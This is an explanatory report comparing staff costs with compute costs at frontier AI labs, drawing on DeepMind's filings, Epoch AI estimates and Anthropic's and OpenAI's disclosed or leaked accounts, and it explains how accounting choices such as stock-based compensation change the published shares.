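# Staff pay and compute as shares of what frontier AI labs spend

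## What counts as staff cost and compute cost, and why do published shares differ?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They spend most of their money on computing power ("compute") and staff. In recent figures for whole companies, compute is more than half of total operating cost and staff is roughly a tenth to a quarter. In older estimates for developing individual models, the staff share is far higher, in some cases near half.

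The low end of the recent range is Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) took the compensation figure from the company's share-sale prospectus. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported total operating expenses of $17.5 billion for the same months. The high end is the Chinese lab Z.ai in the first half of 2025, in a breakdown by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry.

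Published shares vary partly because labs and years differ, but much of the spread comes from different definitions. A company's yearly total includes the cost of the computers that answer customers' questions, which the development cost of a single model excludes. Some totals also include pay in company stock, while others leave it out. A staff share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which total the staff cost was divided by.

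### Staff cost

Staff cost is everything a lab records as the cost of employing people: salaries, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and stock-based compensation. Stock-based compensation is pay in shares or rights to shares. The lab records it as an expense even though it pays no cash.

Some spending related to workers is not counted as staff cost. Labs usually record contractors who label training data through an outside firm as a purchased service, which falls under other costs. The wages of a cloud company's technicians are included in the price of the capacity it rents out, so the lab renting it counts them as compute. Anthropic also matches its employees' charitable donations, which led to about $2 billion in non-cash charges in the third quarter of 2026. It reports those charges as charitable contributions, so they are not counted as staff cost here. Adding them would more than double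 the staff cost of $1.7 billion.

The timing of stock pay can change staff's share of spending by a lot. Stock pay usually takes the form of restricted stock units, each a promise of a share that the employee receives once certain conditions are met. Under US accounting rules, the company values the units on the day it grants them, then spreads that value as an expense over the vesting period, the time the employee has to stay. Suppose a lab grants an engineer units worth $4 million that vest over four years. In the simplest case, it records $1 million of expense a year. If the shares triple in value over those four years, the engineer ends up with $12 million, but the lab still records $4 million in total.

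When a company's valuation rises fast, its recorded stock pay can run well below what employees gain, because units granted at an earlier price are expensed at that price until they vest. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $965 billion the following May, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. New grants are expensed at the higher price, which raises recorded stock pay later.

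Many private companies also hand over the shares only if the company lists on a stock exchange or is bought, because employees would otherwise owe tax on shares they cannot easily sell. Accountants do not treat a listing as probable until it happens, so the company records no expense for these units before then. When it lists, it records a single expense for all the work employees have already done. If the engineer's $4 million grant carried this condition and the lab listed after three years, the lab would record no expense for three years and then $3 million in a single quarter.

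The unrecorded part of stock pay can be large. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026) reported that Anthropic had $32.3 billion of expense on restricted stock units still to recognize at the end of September 2026. That is about thirty times the $1.07 billion of stock-based compensation Anthropic recorded in the quarter. Some of a backlog like this is pay for work that employees have yet to do, and some may be pay for past work that will be recorded only when the company lists. The split matters because pay for past work belongs in the staff share of past quarters, but EconoTimes doesn't give it.

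Cash figures leave out stock pay. Cash burn is the money a company pays out less the money it takes in, and granting shares involves no payment. According to The Information, stock pay typically doesn't reduce cash flow until a company goes public. Before then, the cost falls on existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink as the company issues new shares. After a listing, companies often pay employees' tax bills on vesting shares in cash, or buy shares back. Total operating cost includes stock pay to the extent that the lab has recorded it, but "adjusted" profit usually excludes it. Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin was 15% on its adjusted measure, which also excludes the donation charges, and minus 3% under standard accounting.

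Stock pay is only one reason why cash and cost differ. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic took in $6.6 billion of cash from operations over the first nine months of 2026 but recorded an operating loss of $1.26 billion. A gap like this can also arise when customers pay in advance or the company hasn't yet paid its suppliers.

### Compute cost

Compute cost is the cost of the chips, servers, networking, power and rented cloud capacity that a lab uses to develop and run its models. It has two parts. Research compute is used to develop models. It includes experiments and data generation as well as the final training run, the single large run that produces a released model. Inference compute is used to run the finished models, mainly for customers.

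Company accounts rarely report compute on a single line. Labs generally put inference for paying customers under cost of revenue, and research compute under research and development, alongside researchers' salaries. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026) summarizes leaked accounts for 2025, in which OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier at the time, totaled $17.2 billion. Of that, $10.6 billion fell under research and development, $6.0 billion under cost of revenue, and the rest under sales, marketing and administration. Payments to a supplier are only a rough stand-in for compute, but treating cost of revenue as OpenAI's total compute spending would have missed most of it.

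Published shares also depend on whether a lab rents or buys its compute. Rent counts as a cost in the period when the lab uses the capacity. A lab that buys hardware pays the whole price up front but spreads it over the hardware's useful life in its accounts, as depreciation. If it buys $10 billion of chips with a five-year life, it spends $10 billion in cash in the first year but records a compute cost of $2 billion in each of the five years. Staff pay's share of its cash spending will fall sharply in the year of the purchase and recover afterwards, even if its operations don't change.

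Rental prices also affect the compute share. Anthropic's third quarter included $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A lab's compute share can therefore rise partly because it pays more for the same machines.

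Commitments cover future spending, so comparing their total with one year's payroll would be meaningless. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. Some of this is due as late as 2045, and only $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026.

### Four denominators

The narrowest total in use is the development cost of one model, which includes the researchers who worked on the model and the compute that went into it, but not inference, sales or administration. If the lab owns its chips, the estimate usually includes an amortized cost, the part of the purchase price that corresponds to the model's use of the hardware. Epoch AI's older single-model estimates use this kind of total. Staff make up a large share of these estimates because they exclude so much of the compute bill.

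The research and development expense in a company's accounts covers research staff, research compute and all the models a lab worked on in the year, including those it abandoned. It excludes the sales force and customer inference.

Total operating cost, the broadest measure, is cost of revenue plus all operating expenses. Epoch AI uses it, and leaves out financing costs and changes in the paper value of financial liabilities. Leaving these out makes a large difference. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104.0 billion, of which $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, whose value rose with the company's. Estimating spending from the net loss would give a total about four times too large, and therefore a staff share about a quarter of the correct figure.

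Some published figures compare spending with revenue instead of total costs, so they are not shares of spending and can exceed 100%. The Information reported that OpenAI's stock-based compensation reached $4.4 billion in a year, or 119% of revenue. The figure fits OpenAI's 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion. The same stock pay is about 35% of the $12.5 billion in total costs that 杨 gives for 2024. A ratio to revenue also changes whenever sales do. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the Anthropic prospectus, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure per dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. The ratio fell even though compute spending in that second quarter was four times what it had been a year before.

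The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical lab that in one year records $1 billion in cash pay, $2 billion in stock pay, $5 billion in research compute, $3 billion in inference compute and $1 billion in other costs. It rents all its compute and has $4 billion in revenue.

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cost to total operating cost | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| Cash pay to cash cost | 1 ÷ 10 | 10% |
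| Staff cost to staff cost plus research compute | 3 ÷ 8 | 37.5% |
| Stock pay to revenue | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |

All four shares describe the same lab in the same year. A single-model estimate would give a staff share of 37.5% if the lab developed only one model that year and everyone on the payroll worked on it. Staff would also make up 37.5% of research and development expense if the lab employed only researchers. If a third of the staff cost belongs to sales and administration instead, research staff make up 2 out of 7, or 29%, of that expense.

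If revenue doubles to 8 and nothing else changes, stock pay falls from 50% of revenue to 25%, but the staff share of total operating cost stays the same.

Now suppose that all the stock pay depends on a listing. Before the listing, the lab records none of it, so staff cost is 1 out of a recorded total of 10, or 10%. If the lab lists in the third of three identical years, it records 6 of stock pay at once (2 for that year and 4 for the two before). Staff cost is then 7 out of 16, or 44%, even though pay hasn't changed.

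### Which sources to trust

Audited filings are the best evidence, because an auditor has checked the figures and the company is legally answerable for them. Google DeepMind's British company files accounts every year, and two Chinese labs, Z.ai and MiniMax, had to publish detailed accounts for their stock-market listings in January 2026. Anthropic's prospectus is nearly as good, but Rijo points out that the interim statements in the November amendment, which run to September 2026, are unaudited. The original October filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), also has the usual notice on its cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed". Even in audited accounts, companies have some freedom in how they group their costs, so two labs with identical spending could publish rather different figures for compute.

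Leaked audited accounts rank next. In June 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, using documents that the Financial Times had independently verified. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) relayed the newspaper's own version, with the same $34 billion of spending against $13 billion of revenue. There is little reason to doubt the totals. But readers get only the lines a journalist chose to print, usually without the company's notes on what each line contains, and those notes matter most for working out a staff share.

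Press reports of investor documents are weaker evidence, because the documents may contain forecasts and companies write them to raise money. Epoch AI's 2025 figures for Anthropic rest on such reports. Epoch AI estimated total expenses of $9.7 billion by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion. The prospectus later put revenue at $4.585 billion, close to the figure Epoch AI used. The loss figure is less reliable because it was a projection of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), and many companies' versions of that measure also leave out stock pay. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

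The last type of source is outside models, which multiply an estimated headcount by an assumed salary, and estimated chip-hours by an assumed price, so an error in any input carries through to the result. Definitions also change as people repeat the results. In the June 2026 blog post *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer*, the investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that Anthropic spends 2.3 times its payroll on compute. Epoch AI's table gives the same ratio, $6.8 billion to $2.9 billion, but only if the whole $2.9 billion is payroll, and Epoch AI states that it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. Tunguz also gives figures of about $2 million of compute per employee and pay of $500,000 or more, which would make the ratio as high as four.

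## How large was the staff share in DeepMind's accounts and in estimates for single models?

The staff share is well above the recent company-wide figures in two older sets of figures. In the accounts of DeepMind's British company, staff cost was between 59% and 91% of expenses in every year from 2016 to 2024, but those expenses appear to leave out most of the compute that its researchers use. In Epoch AI's 2024 estimates for four well-known models, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost. These estimates include compute, but for far fewer experiments than labs now seem to run.

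### DeepMind's accounts

DeepMind Technologies Limited, the British company that Google bought in 2014, is one legal entity inside Alphabet, Google's parent. It covers less than Google DeepMind, the division that Google formed in 2023 by merging DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain. The company reports nearly all its costs on a single line, administration expenses, so that figure is close to its total operating cost. A note to the accounts gives the part spent on "staff costs and other related costs".

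The 2024 figures below come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, which the directors approved in July 2025. The two previous filings of the same title (2023 and 2024) cover 2021 to 2023. For earlier years, the staff figures come from press reports on the filings: Business Insider for 2016 and 2017, Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* for 2018, The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* for 2019, and Analytics India Magazine for 2020. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* gives the 2020 staff figure as the figure for 2019, apparently by mistake. The table stops at 2024. The 2025 accounts were due on 30 September 2026, according to CompTrack's company profile, *DeepMind Technologies Limited*.

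| Year | Staff cost (£m) | Administration expenses (£m) | Staff share of administration expenses | All other expenses (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104.7 | 164.0 | 63.8% | 59 |
| 2017 | 200 | 333.8 | 59.9% | 134 |
| 2018 | 398 | 568 | 70.1% | 170 |
| 2019 | 468 | 717 | 65.3% | 249 |
| 2020 | 473 | 780 | 60.6% | 307 |
| 2021 | 969.4 | 1,253.5 | 77.3% | 284 |
| 2022 | 594.5 | 1,009.6 | 58.9% | 415 |
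| 2023 | 826.2 | 1,390.6 | 59.4% | 564 |
| 2024 | 1,011.9 | 1,114.3 | 90.8% | 102 |

The staff line covers somewhat more than pay. In 2016 it also included travel, office hardware and software, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, which presumed that it included stock-based compensation too. The 2022 accounts support that presumption. Staff costs more than doubled in 2021 and then fell by 39% in 2022, when the directors attributed the lower expenses to "a reduction in staff costs including stock based compensation and other related charges". They gave no separate figure for stock pay, so it is unclear how much of the 2021 peak it made up.

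The staff share jumped to 91% in 2024 for a different reason, mainly that all other expenses fell from £564 million to £102 million, while staff cost rose by £186 million. The directors attribute the fall in total expenses to lower recharges, which are bills from other companies in the group. Staff recharges rose that year, so the recharges that fell must have been for other things, which are not identified in the filing. Compute is an obvious possibility, and Google may also have changed where it books some central services. If other expenses had stayed at their 2023 level, the staff share would have been 64%, so only about 5 of the 31 percentage points come from higher staff cost.

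#### Why 91% is not Google DeepMind's staff share

DeepMind Technologies states that other Alphabet companies employ its whole workforce, and the £1,011.9 million is what those companies charged it for staff. The amount therefore depends on Alphabet's internal pricing as well as on salaries. The auditor, Ernst & Young, considered the risk that managers might override the controls on these charges, reviewed the pricing policy and tested the calculations, so the figure is a reliable record of what the company was charged. It is not the payroll of Google DeepMind as a whole, because the accounts cover only one company. The directors also wrote that the merger with Google Brain had no impact on the company's operations, which suggests that the cost of Brain's researchers, many of them in the United States, stayed in other companies' accounts.

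Staff cost as a share of turnover (76% in 2024) isn't a useful measure either. DeepMind's customers are other parts of Alphabet, and it sets its fee by adding a margin to its own expenses, so the ratio would only reflect the size of that margin. Turnover exceeded administration expenses by 7% in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 19% in 2024.

The larger problem is that compute is missing from the accounts. DeepMind Technologies owns almost no computers. Its IT assets originally cost £709,000, and it had written them down to nothing by the end of 2023. The only equipment it bought in 2024 was £6,000 of furniture and fixtures.

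The company's energy use gives a second check. DeepMind Technologies used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip at the time, needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Even if the offices had used no energy, 0.84 megawatts would have run only about 600 of these chips. The clusters that trained frontier models in 2024 had tens of thousands of chips and drew tens of megawatts.

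The energy figure is imprecise. It fell from 9.7 million kilowatt-hours in 2022 to 6.7 million in 2023, mainly because the company replaced estimates with actual readings, and the 2024 figure relies more on estimates again. But an error of that size is much smaller than the difference between an office's energy use and a training cluster's.

The energy test rules out that DeepMind ran a large cluster itself, but the company could still have paid for one. The energy figure covers only sites under DeepMind's control, so if Google ran the chips and billed DeepMind for them, the energy would appear in Google's total and the bill in DeepMind's expenses.

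Earlier accounts did include such charges. In the 2019 filing, the directors named technical infrastructure and staff as main reasons costs had grown. TechTalks' *DeepMind's annual report* took technical infrastructure to mean mainly Google's cloud and AI chips. Analytics India Magazine noted that the amount Google charged for them is not public. It may well have been less than an outside customer would pay.

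The last column of the table is a rough ceiling on the compute charge, because it includes everything outside the staff line. The ceiling was £249 million in 2019 and £564 million in 2023. In 2024 it was £102 million (about $130 million), which also included rent, professional fees and donations. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for research and development a year later were about eighty times as much. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini models in this period, so most of its compute must have been in the accounts of Google or another Alphabet company.

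The true share is therefore probably much lower, but nobody can calculate it from these accounts. If the researchers DeepMind Technologies paid for in 2024 had used another £3 billion of compute that Google never billed to the company, staff cost would have been 25% of the combined total. If they had used another £1 billion, it would have been 48%.

The accounts are better evidence of growth in the staff bill, which rose almost tenfold between 2016 and 2024, or about 33% a year. DeepMind had around 1,000 employees when it filed its 2019 accounts, according to The Standard, so the staff bill in those accounts comes to roughly £470,000 per employee. That is an upper estimate of average pay, since the staff bill includes other items.

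### Epoch AI's estimates for four models

An outside estimate can include the compute that DeepMind's accounts leave out, but it requires more assumptions. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Cottier, Rahman, Fattorini and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, estimated the cost of developing OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta's OPT-175B and Google's Gemini Ultra. These models date from 2020 to 2023. The calculation has four parts.

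The first is hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimated how many chips the final training run used and for how long, then priced the chips together with their servers and networking. They counted only the value the hardware lost during the run, assuming that chips lose value as newer ones offer more computation per dollar. If hardware loses half its value every two years, for example, it loses about 8% during a three-month run. A cluster worth $500 million at the start would then add about $41 million to the model's cost.

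The energy cost depends on the chips' rated power, how close to that rating they run, the overhead for cooling and the price of electricity. It was only 2% to 6% of the total, so errors in estimating it hardly affect the staff share.

The third part is an allowance for experiments. A lab does many smaller runs before the final one, and some runs fail. Few details of these runs are published. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the compute cost of the final run by a factor they put between 1.2 and 4, with a middle value of about 2.2. At the middle value, the final run is 45% of the model's total compute.

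The staff estimate for each model multiplied the estimated working time of the contributors named in its technical paper by typical pay at the lab, including equity and the employer's other costs. An author list is an uncertain guide to working time, because some people on it worked on the project for only a few weeks, while managers, recruiters and engineers who maintain shared systems may not appear at all.

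Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development cost across the four models when equity is included, and 19% to 33% when it is not. With equity, Gemini Ultra had the highest share, 49%, which Cottier and colleagues considered unusually high for a frontier model. Its technical paper lists hundreds of contributors. If a model's staff share drops from 49% to 33% when equity is left out, equity must be about half of its staff cost.

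### Are the single-model shares too high?

The allowance for experiments is the weakest of these assumptions, and later evidence suggests that it was too small. In March 2026 Epoch AI compared the cost of all research compute with the cost of final training runs at three companies. The total was 10.4 times the cost of final runs at OpenAI in 2024, 8.1 times at Z.ai and 4.4 times at MiniMax. All three multiples are above the top of the 2024 paper's range.

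For example, Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware and energy for Gemini Ultra's final training run cost about $30 million. Multiplying this by the middle allowance of 2.2 gives about $66 million for compute, and a staff share of 49% implies a staff cost of about $63 million. The table holds staff cost at $63 million and changes only the allowance.

| Allowance for experiments | Total compute ÷ final run | Compute cost ($m) | Gemini Ultra's staff share | Share for a model that starts at 29% |
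|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 paper, middle value | 2.2 | 66 | 49% | 29% |
| As at MiniMax | 4.4 | 133 | 32% | 17% |
| As at Z.ai | 8.1 | 244 | 21% | 10% |
| As at OpenAI in 2024 | 10.4 | 313 | 17% | 8% |

With OpenAI's ratio, Gemini Ultra's staff share falls by about two thirds. Even within the 2024 paper's range, an allowance of 1.2 would give the model a staff share of 64%, and an allowance of 4 would give 35%. The estimated staff share for a single model thus depends heavily on a quantity that labs rarely disclose.

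The lower figures in the table are too low to serve as corrected estimates, though, because the two studies measure different things. The 2024 paper's estimates are meant to cover the compute that went into one model. Epoch AI's 2026 percentages cover everything a company's researchers ran, including work on models it abandoned or had not yet released and research that wasn't for any particular model. The lower figures attribute all of that compute to one model but count only the staff who worked on that model.

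DeepMind's accounts suggest how much staff spending the single-model estimate leaves out. The British company spent £826 million, or about $1 billion, on staff in 2023, the year Google announced Gemini. The $63 million implied for Gemini Ultra is around 6% of that, and the real percentage is lower because part of the Gemini team was in the United States. Some of the other 94% went to unrelated science, but some paid the people who ran the experiments that a wider definition of compute includes. If that definition also doubled the relevant staff cost to $127 million, Gemini Ultra's staff share at OpenAI's ratio would be 29% instead of 17%.

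The dates also differ, since GPT-3 came out in 2020 and the 2026 comparison uses OpenAI's spending in 2024, when the company was running far more projects at once. The small allowance may have been about right for GPT-3 but wrong for a later model. Prices differ too, because the 2024 paper charges for wear on hardware the lab is assumed to own, whereas a lab that rents also pays the cloud company's profit. Renting raises the compute cost and lowers the staff share, even with the same researchers and experiments.

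## What share do OpenAI, Anthropic and the listed Chinese labs spend on staff?

Company-wide figures can be compared without deciding which researchers and experiments belong to which model. In the recent periods with a full staff figure, staff accounted for 10% to 23% of total operating cost and compute for 53% to 62%. The best figures for OpenAI exclude cash salaries and cover only stock-based compensation, which was about 35% of total operating cost in 2024 and perhaps 18% in 2025.

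Amounts in the table are in billions of US dollars. Each share is the compute or staff figure divided by that row's total, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Company and period | Total operating cost | Compute | Staff | Compute share | Staff share | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 12.48 | about 7 | 4.4 (stock pay only) | 56% | at least 35% | Total: leaked audited accounts. Compute: outside estimate. Stock pay: press report |
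| OpenAI, 2025 | 34.0 | 17.2 (charges from Microsoft) | about 6 (stock pay only) | 51% | at least 18% | Total and Microsoft charges: leaked audited accounts. Stock pay: reported projection |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | about 15 | – | 2.3 (stock pay only) | – | at least 15% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, 2024 | about 3.4 | about 2.4 | – | about 73% | at most 27% | Derived from press reports on the draft prospectus |
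| Anthropic, 2025 | 12.65 | 7.33 | – | 58% | at most 42% | Press reports on the draft prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 16.98 | 8.95 | 3.15 | 53% | 19% | Prospectus; total derived |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | 17.52 | 9.86 | 1.7 | 56% | 10% | Amended prospectus, unaudited; total derived |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 0.314 | 0.180 | 0.048 | 57% | 15% | Listing document |
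| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.072 | 62% | 23% | Listing document |

### OpenAI

The leaked accounts that Zitron published divide OpenAI's 2024 costs into research and development ($7.81 billion), cost of revenue ($2.65 billion), sales and marketing ($1.11 billion) and administration ($0.91 billion). Staff pay is spread across these categories, so the table uses the $4.4 billion of stock pay that The Information reported.

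An estimate of compute spending gives a rough upper limit on cash salaries. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion for research and $2 billion for inference. Neither amount exceeds the matching line in the accounts. Compute and stock pay total $11.4 billion, which leaves about $1.1 billion for salaries, advertising, rent, data, legal fees and everything else. If the compute and stock pay figures are both right, the staff share was between 35% and 44%.

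The figures are only just compatible, though. Sales, marketing and administration cost $2.0 billion, so at least $0.9 billion of that must have been stock pay or compute. That is possible at a company that pays largely in shares, but one of the two figures may be somewhat too high. If compute was $6 billion, the upper limit on the staff share rises to 52%.

In 2025 total costs rose to $34 billion. Zitron's article doesn't include the audited figure for stock pay, so the table uses an earlier projection of about $6 billion, or 18% of the total. Each $1 billion of error in that projection would change the share by about three percentage points.

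Adding cash pay requires an assumption about how OpenAI splits pay between cash and stock. If the 2024 figures are right, stock was at least 80% of staff cost that year, and the same mix in 2025 would put staff cost at up to $7.5 billion, or 22% of total spending. If OpenAI instead had the mix Anthropic had in the third quarter of 2026, when stock was 63% of staff cost, its 2025 staff cost would be $9.5 billion, or 28%. The staff share for 2025 was therefore probably between 20% and 30%, if the projection was about right.

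The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 is the least certain in the table. According to press reports, stock pay was $2.3 billion and total costs were about $15 billion, which makes stock pay about 15% of the total. Adding cash pay under the same two assumptions would raise the staff share to between 19% and 24%.

#### Why the Microsoft figure is an imperfect measure of compute

Microsoft's charges made up 55% of OpenAI's research and development expense in 2025 and 81% of its cost of revenue. Zitron thinks the research charges were most likely for training models. The $17.2 billion total is what OpenAI recorded as expense, which is the right basis for a share of operating cost. It differs from the cash OpenAI paid that year, since it still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at year-end.

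The $17.2 billion could overstate compute because it may include the share of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft. Press reports have put that share at 20%, which would be $2.6 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion. Zitron describes the $17.2 billion as charges for services, so it may exclude the revenue share, but the published lines don't show whether it does. If it includes the full share, at most $14.6 billion was for compute, or 43% of total operating cost.

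It could also understate compute, because OpenAI rented capacity from other companies in 2025, including CoreWeave and Oracle. The published lines leave $8.6 billion of research and development expense that did not go to Microsoft, which must include researchers' pay and any research compute from other suppliers. If other suppliers provided $3 billion of compute and none of the Microsoft charges were revenue share, the compute share would be 59%. The 51% in the table is roughly midway between the two cases.

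### Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus lists personnel and compute as separate expenses, so its staff share is much easier to work out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) puts personnel expenses at $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Adding the operating loss of $0.693 billion to revenue of $16.286 billion gives a total operating cost of $16.979 billion, of which staff made up 19% and compute 53%.

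IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter personnel costs at just over $1.7 billion. Sacra put its compute and infrastructure costs at $9.863 billion. Adding the operating loss of $0.567 billion to revenue of $16.956 billion gives total spending of $17.523 billion, of which staff made up 10% and compute and infrastructure 56%.

Anthropic's staff share halved in the third quarter because total operating cost rose to about double its first-half quarterly average. Staff cost rose 8% from its first-half average of $1.58 billion per quarter.

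Kabir calculated that staff cost about $107,000 per employee per month. About $40,000 of that is cash pay, benefits and payroll taxes, and the rest is stock. The average is a little low because the company was still hiring and the calculation divides the quarter's cost by the number of employees at the end of the quarter.

#### The remaining costs

Costs other than staff and compute were $4.9 billion in the first half (29% of the total) and $6.0 billion in the third quarter (34%). The largest identified item is the donation matching program, which made up about $2 billion of the third-quarter figure. The remaining $4 billion probably includes marketing, outside contractors, professional fees and commissions to the cloud platforms that resell Anthropic's models.

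The shares depend more on how the donation charges are classified than on any uncertainty in the payroll figure. Leaving the charges out of the total raises the third-quarter staff share from 10% to 11% and the compute share from 56% to 63%. Counting them as staff cost, on the view that matching an employee's gift is a job benefit, would raise the staff share to 21%.

#### Did a one-off item raise the first-half figure?

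In February 2026 Anthropic launched an offer that let current and former employees sell $5 billion to $6 billion of their shares, according to Sacra. Such a sale can add to staff costs, because if a company, or in some cases an investor, buys employees' shares for more than their fair value, accountants treat the excess as pay. Employees' shares often have a lower fair value than the preferred shares sold to investors, so an offer near the investors' price can produce a large expense.

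The filed figures are consistent with some effect of this kind but don't prove it. EconoTimes reported that first-half personnel expenses rose 486% from a year earlier, so they were about $0.54 billion in the first half of 2025. Stock pay rose by $1.9 billion, so it must have been between $1.9 billion and $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or $0.95 billion to $1.2 billion per quarter. Third-quarter stock pay was $1.07 billion, within that range.

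Stock pay would normally have risen over this period, as Anthropic hired more people and made new grants at higher valuations. It did not clearly rise, which suggests that something temporary may have raised the first-half figure. But Anthropic linked the increase over the previous year to growth in headcount, from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026.

Even a large one-off expense would explain only part of the drop. If $1 billion of the first-half staff cost came from the share sale, the staff share without it would be 13%, still above the third quarter's 10%.

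#### Earlier years

*We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) relays Reuters' figures from the draft prospectus. Operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion (58%) for compute and infrastructure. The remaining $5.32 billion covered staff and everything else, so staff accounted for at most 42%.

Figures in the same article suggest that compute made up roughly 73% of total costs in 2024. Revenue grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, so it was about $0.38 billion in 2024. Adding the 2024 operating loss of $2.98 billion gives total costs of about $3.4 billion. Compute spending tripled in 2025, so it was about $2.4 billion in 2024. Both multiples are rounded, so the compute share could be several percentage points higher or lower. The only information for 2023 is that personnel costs were more than twice revenue, which isn't enough to calculate their share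 of spending.

A comparison of staff with compute alone reaches back to the first half of 2025, when compute cost $2.33 billion.

| Anthropic | Staff ($bn) | Compute ($bn) | Staff as a share of the two combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 0.54 | 2.33 | 19% |
| First half of 2026 | 3.15 | 8.95 | 26% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 1.7 | 9.86 | 15% |

Anthropic's staff bill grew faster than its compute bill for a year. In the third quarter of 2026, compute spending grew much faster, partly because Anthropic was paying more for short-term capacity.

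#### How close was Epoch AI's estimate?

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion (70%) on compute. The estimate grouped staff with all other costs in the remaining $2.9 billion.

| Anthropic, 2025 ($bn) | Epoch AI's estimate | Draft prospectus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 6.8 | 7.33 | 0.53 |
| Staff and other | 2.9 | 5.32 | 2.42 |
| Total | 9.7 | 12.65 | 2.95 |
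| Compute share | 70% | 58% | −12 points |

The compute estimate was only 7% too low. About four fifths of the missing cost was in staff and other expenses, which were nearly double the estimate. This is likely because the estimate relied on a projected loss of $5.2 billion that left out stock pay, which Epoch AI meant to include. The operating loss was $8.06 billion. Other estimates that work backward from a reported loss could have the same problem, which would tend to make the staff share too low and the compute share too high.

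#### Stock pay still to come

In September 2026, Anthropic had yet to record $32.3 billion of restricted stock unit expense, almost twice its total operating cost for the third quarter. The effect on staff's share of later spending depends on when the company records this expense. Anthropic already records about $1 billion of stock pay a quarter, so the expense for at least some of its awards doesn't depend on a listing.

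Suppose first that the whole amount is for future work and Anthropic records it evenly over three years. Stock pay would then be $2.7 billion a quarter before any new grants, two and a half times the third-quarter figure. If all other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, the staff share would rise from 10% to 17%. If other costs doubled, the share would be a little under 10%. The backlog can add billions to staff cost without raising the staff share, as long as compute spending keeps growing fast enough.

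A listing could have a sharper effect if part of the backlog is for past work. If that part were $10 billion, for example, and Anthropic recorded it in a quarter otherwise like the third, staff cost would be $11.7 billion out of $27.5 billion, or 43%. The share would fall back in the next quarter. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that it had approval to list on Nasdaq by 17 November, so any such expense would probably appear in its next accounts.

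#### Anthropic's own use of Claude

In the prospectus, Anthropic also values its employees' use of Claude models at the prices customers pay, not at what that use costs the company. Neely (2026) points out in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)* that in April 2026 this value exceeded the month's personnel expense, excluding stock pay, for the first time. That expense averaged between about $120 million and $210 million a month, based on the first-half figures.

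Neely stresses that Anthropic doesn't pay retail prices for its own models. The actual cost of running them for employees should already be in the compute and infrastructure line, so adding the list-price value of that use to compute would count it twice and understate the staff share.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

The two listed Chinese labs are far smaller. Anthropic's operating cost in the third quarter of 2026 was about 56 times what Z.ai spent in the first half of 2025, yet the division between staff and compute is broadly similar. Epoch AI's breakdown of their listing documents, in millions of dollars, separates the two kinds of compute:

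| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| Other | 86 | 48 |
| Total operating cost | 314 | 312 |

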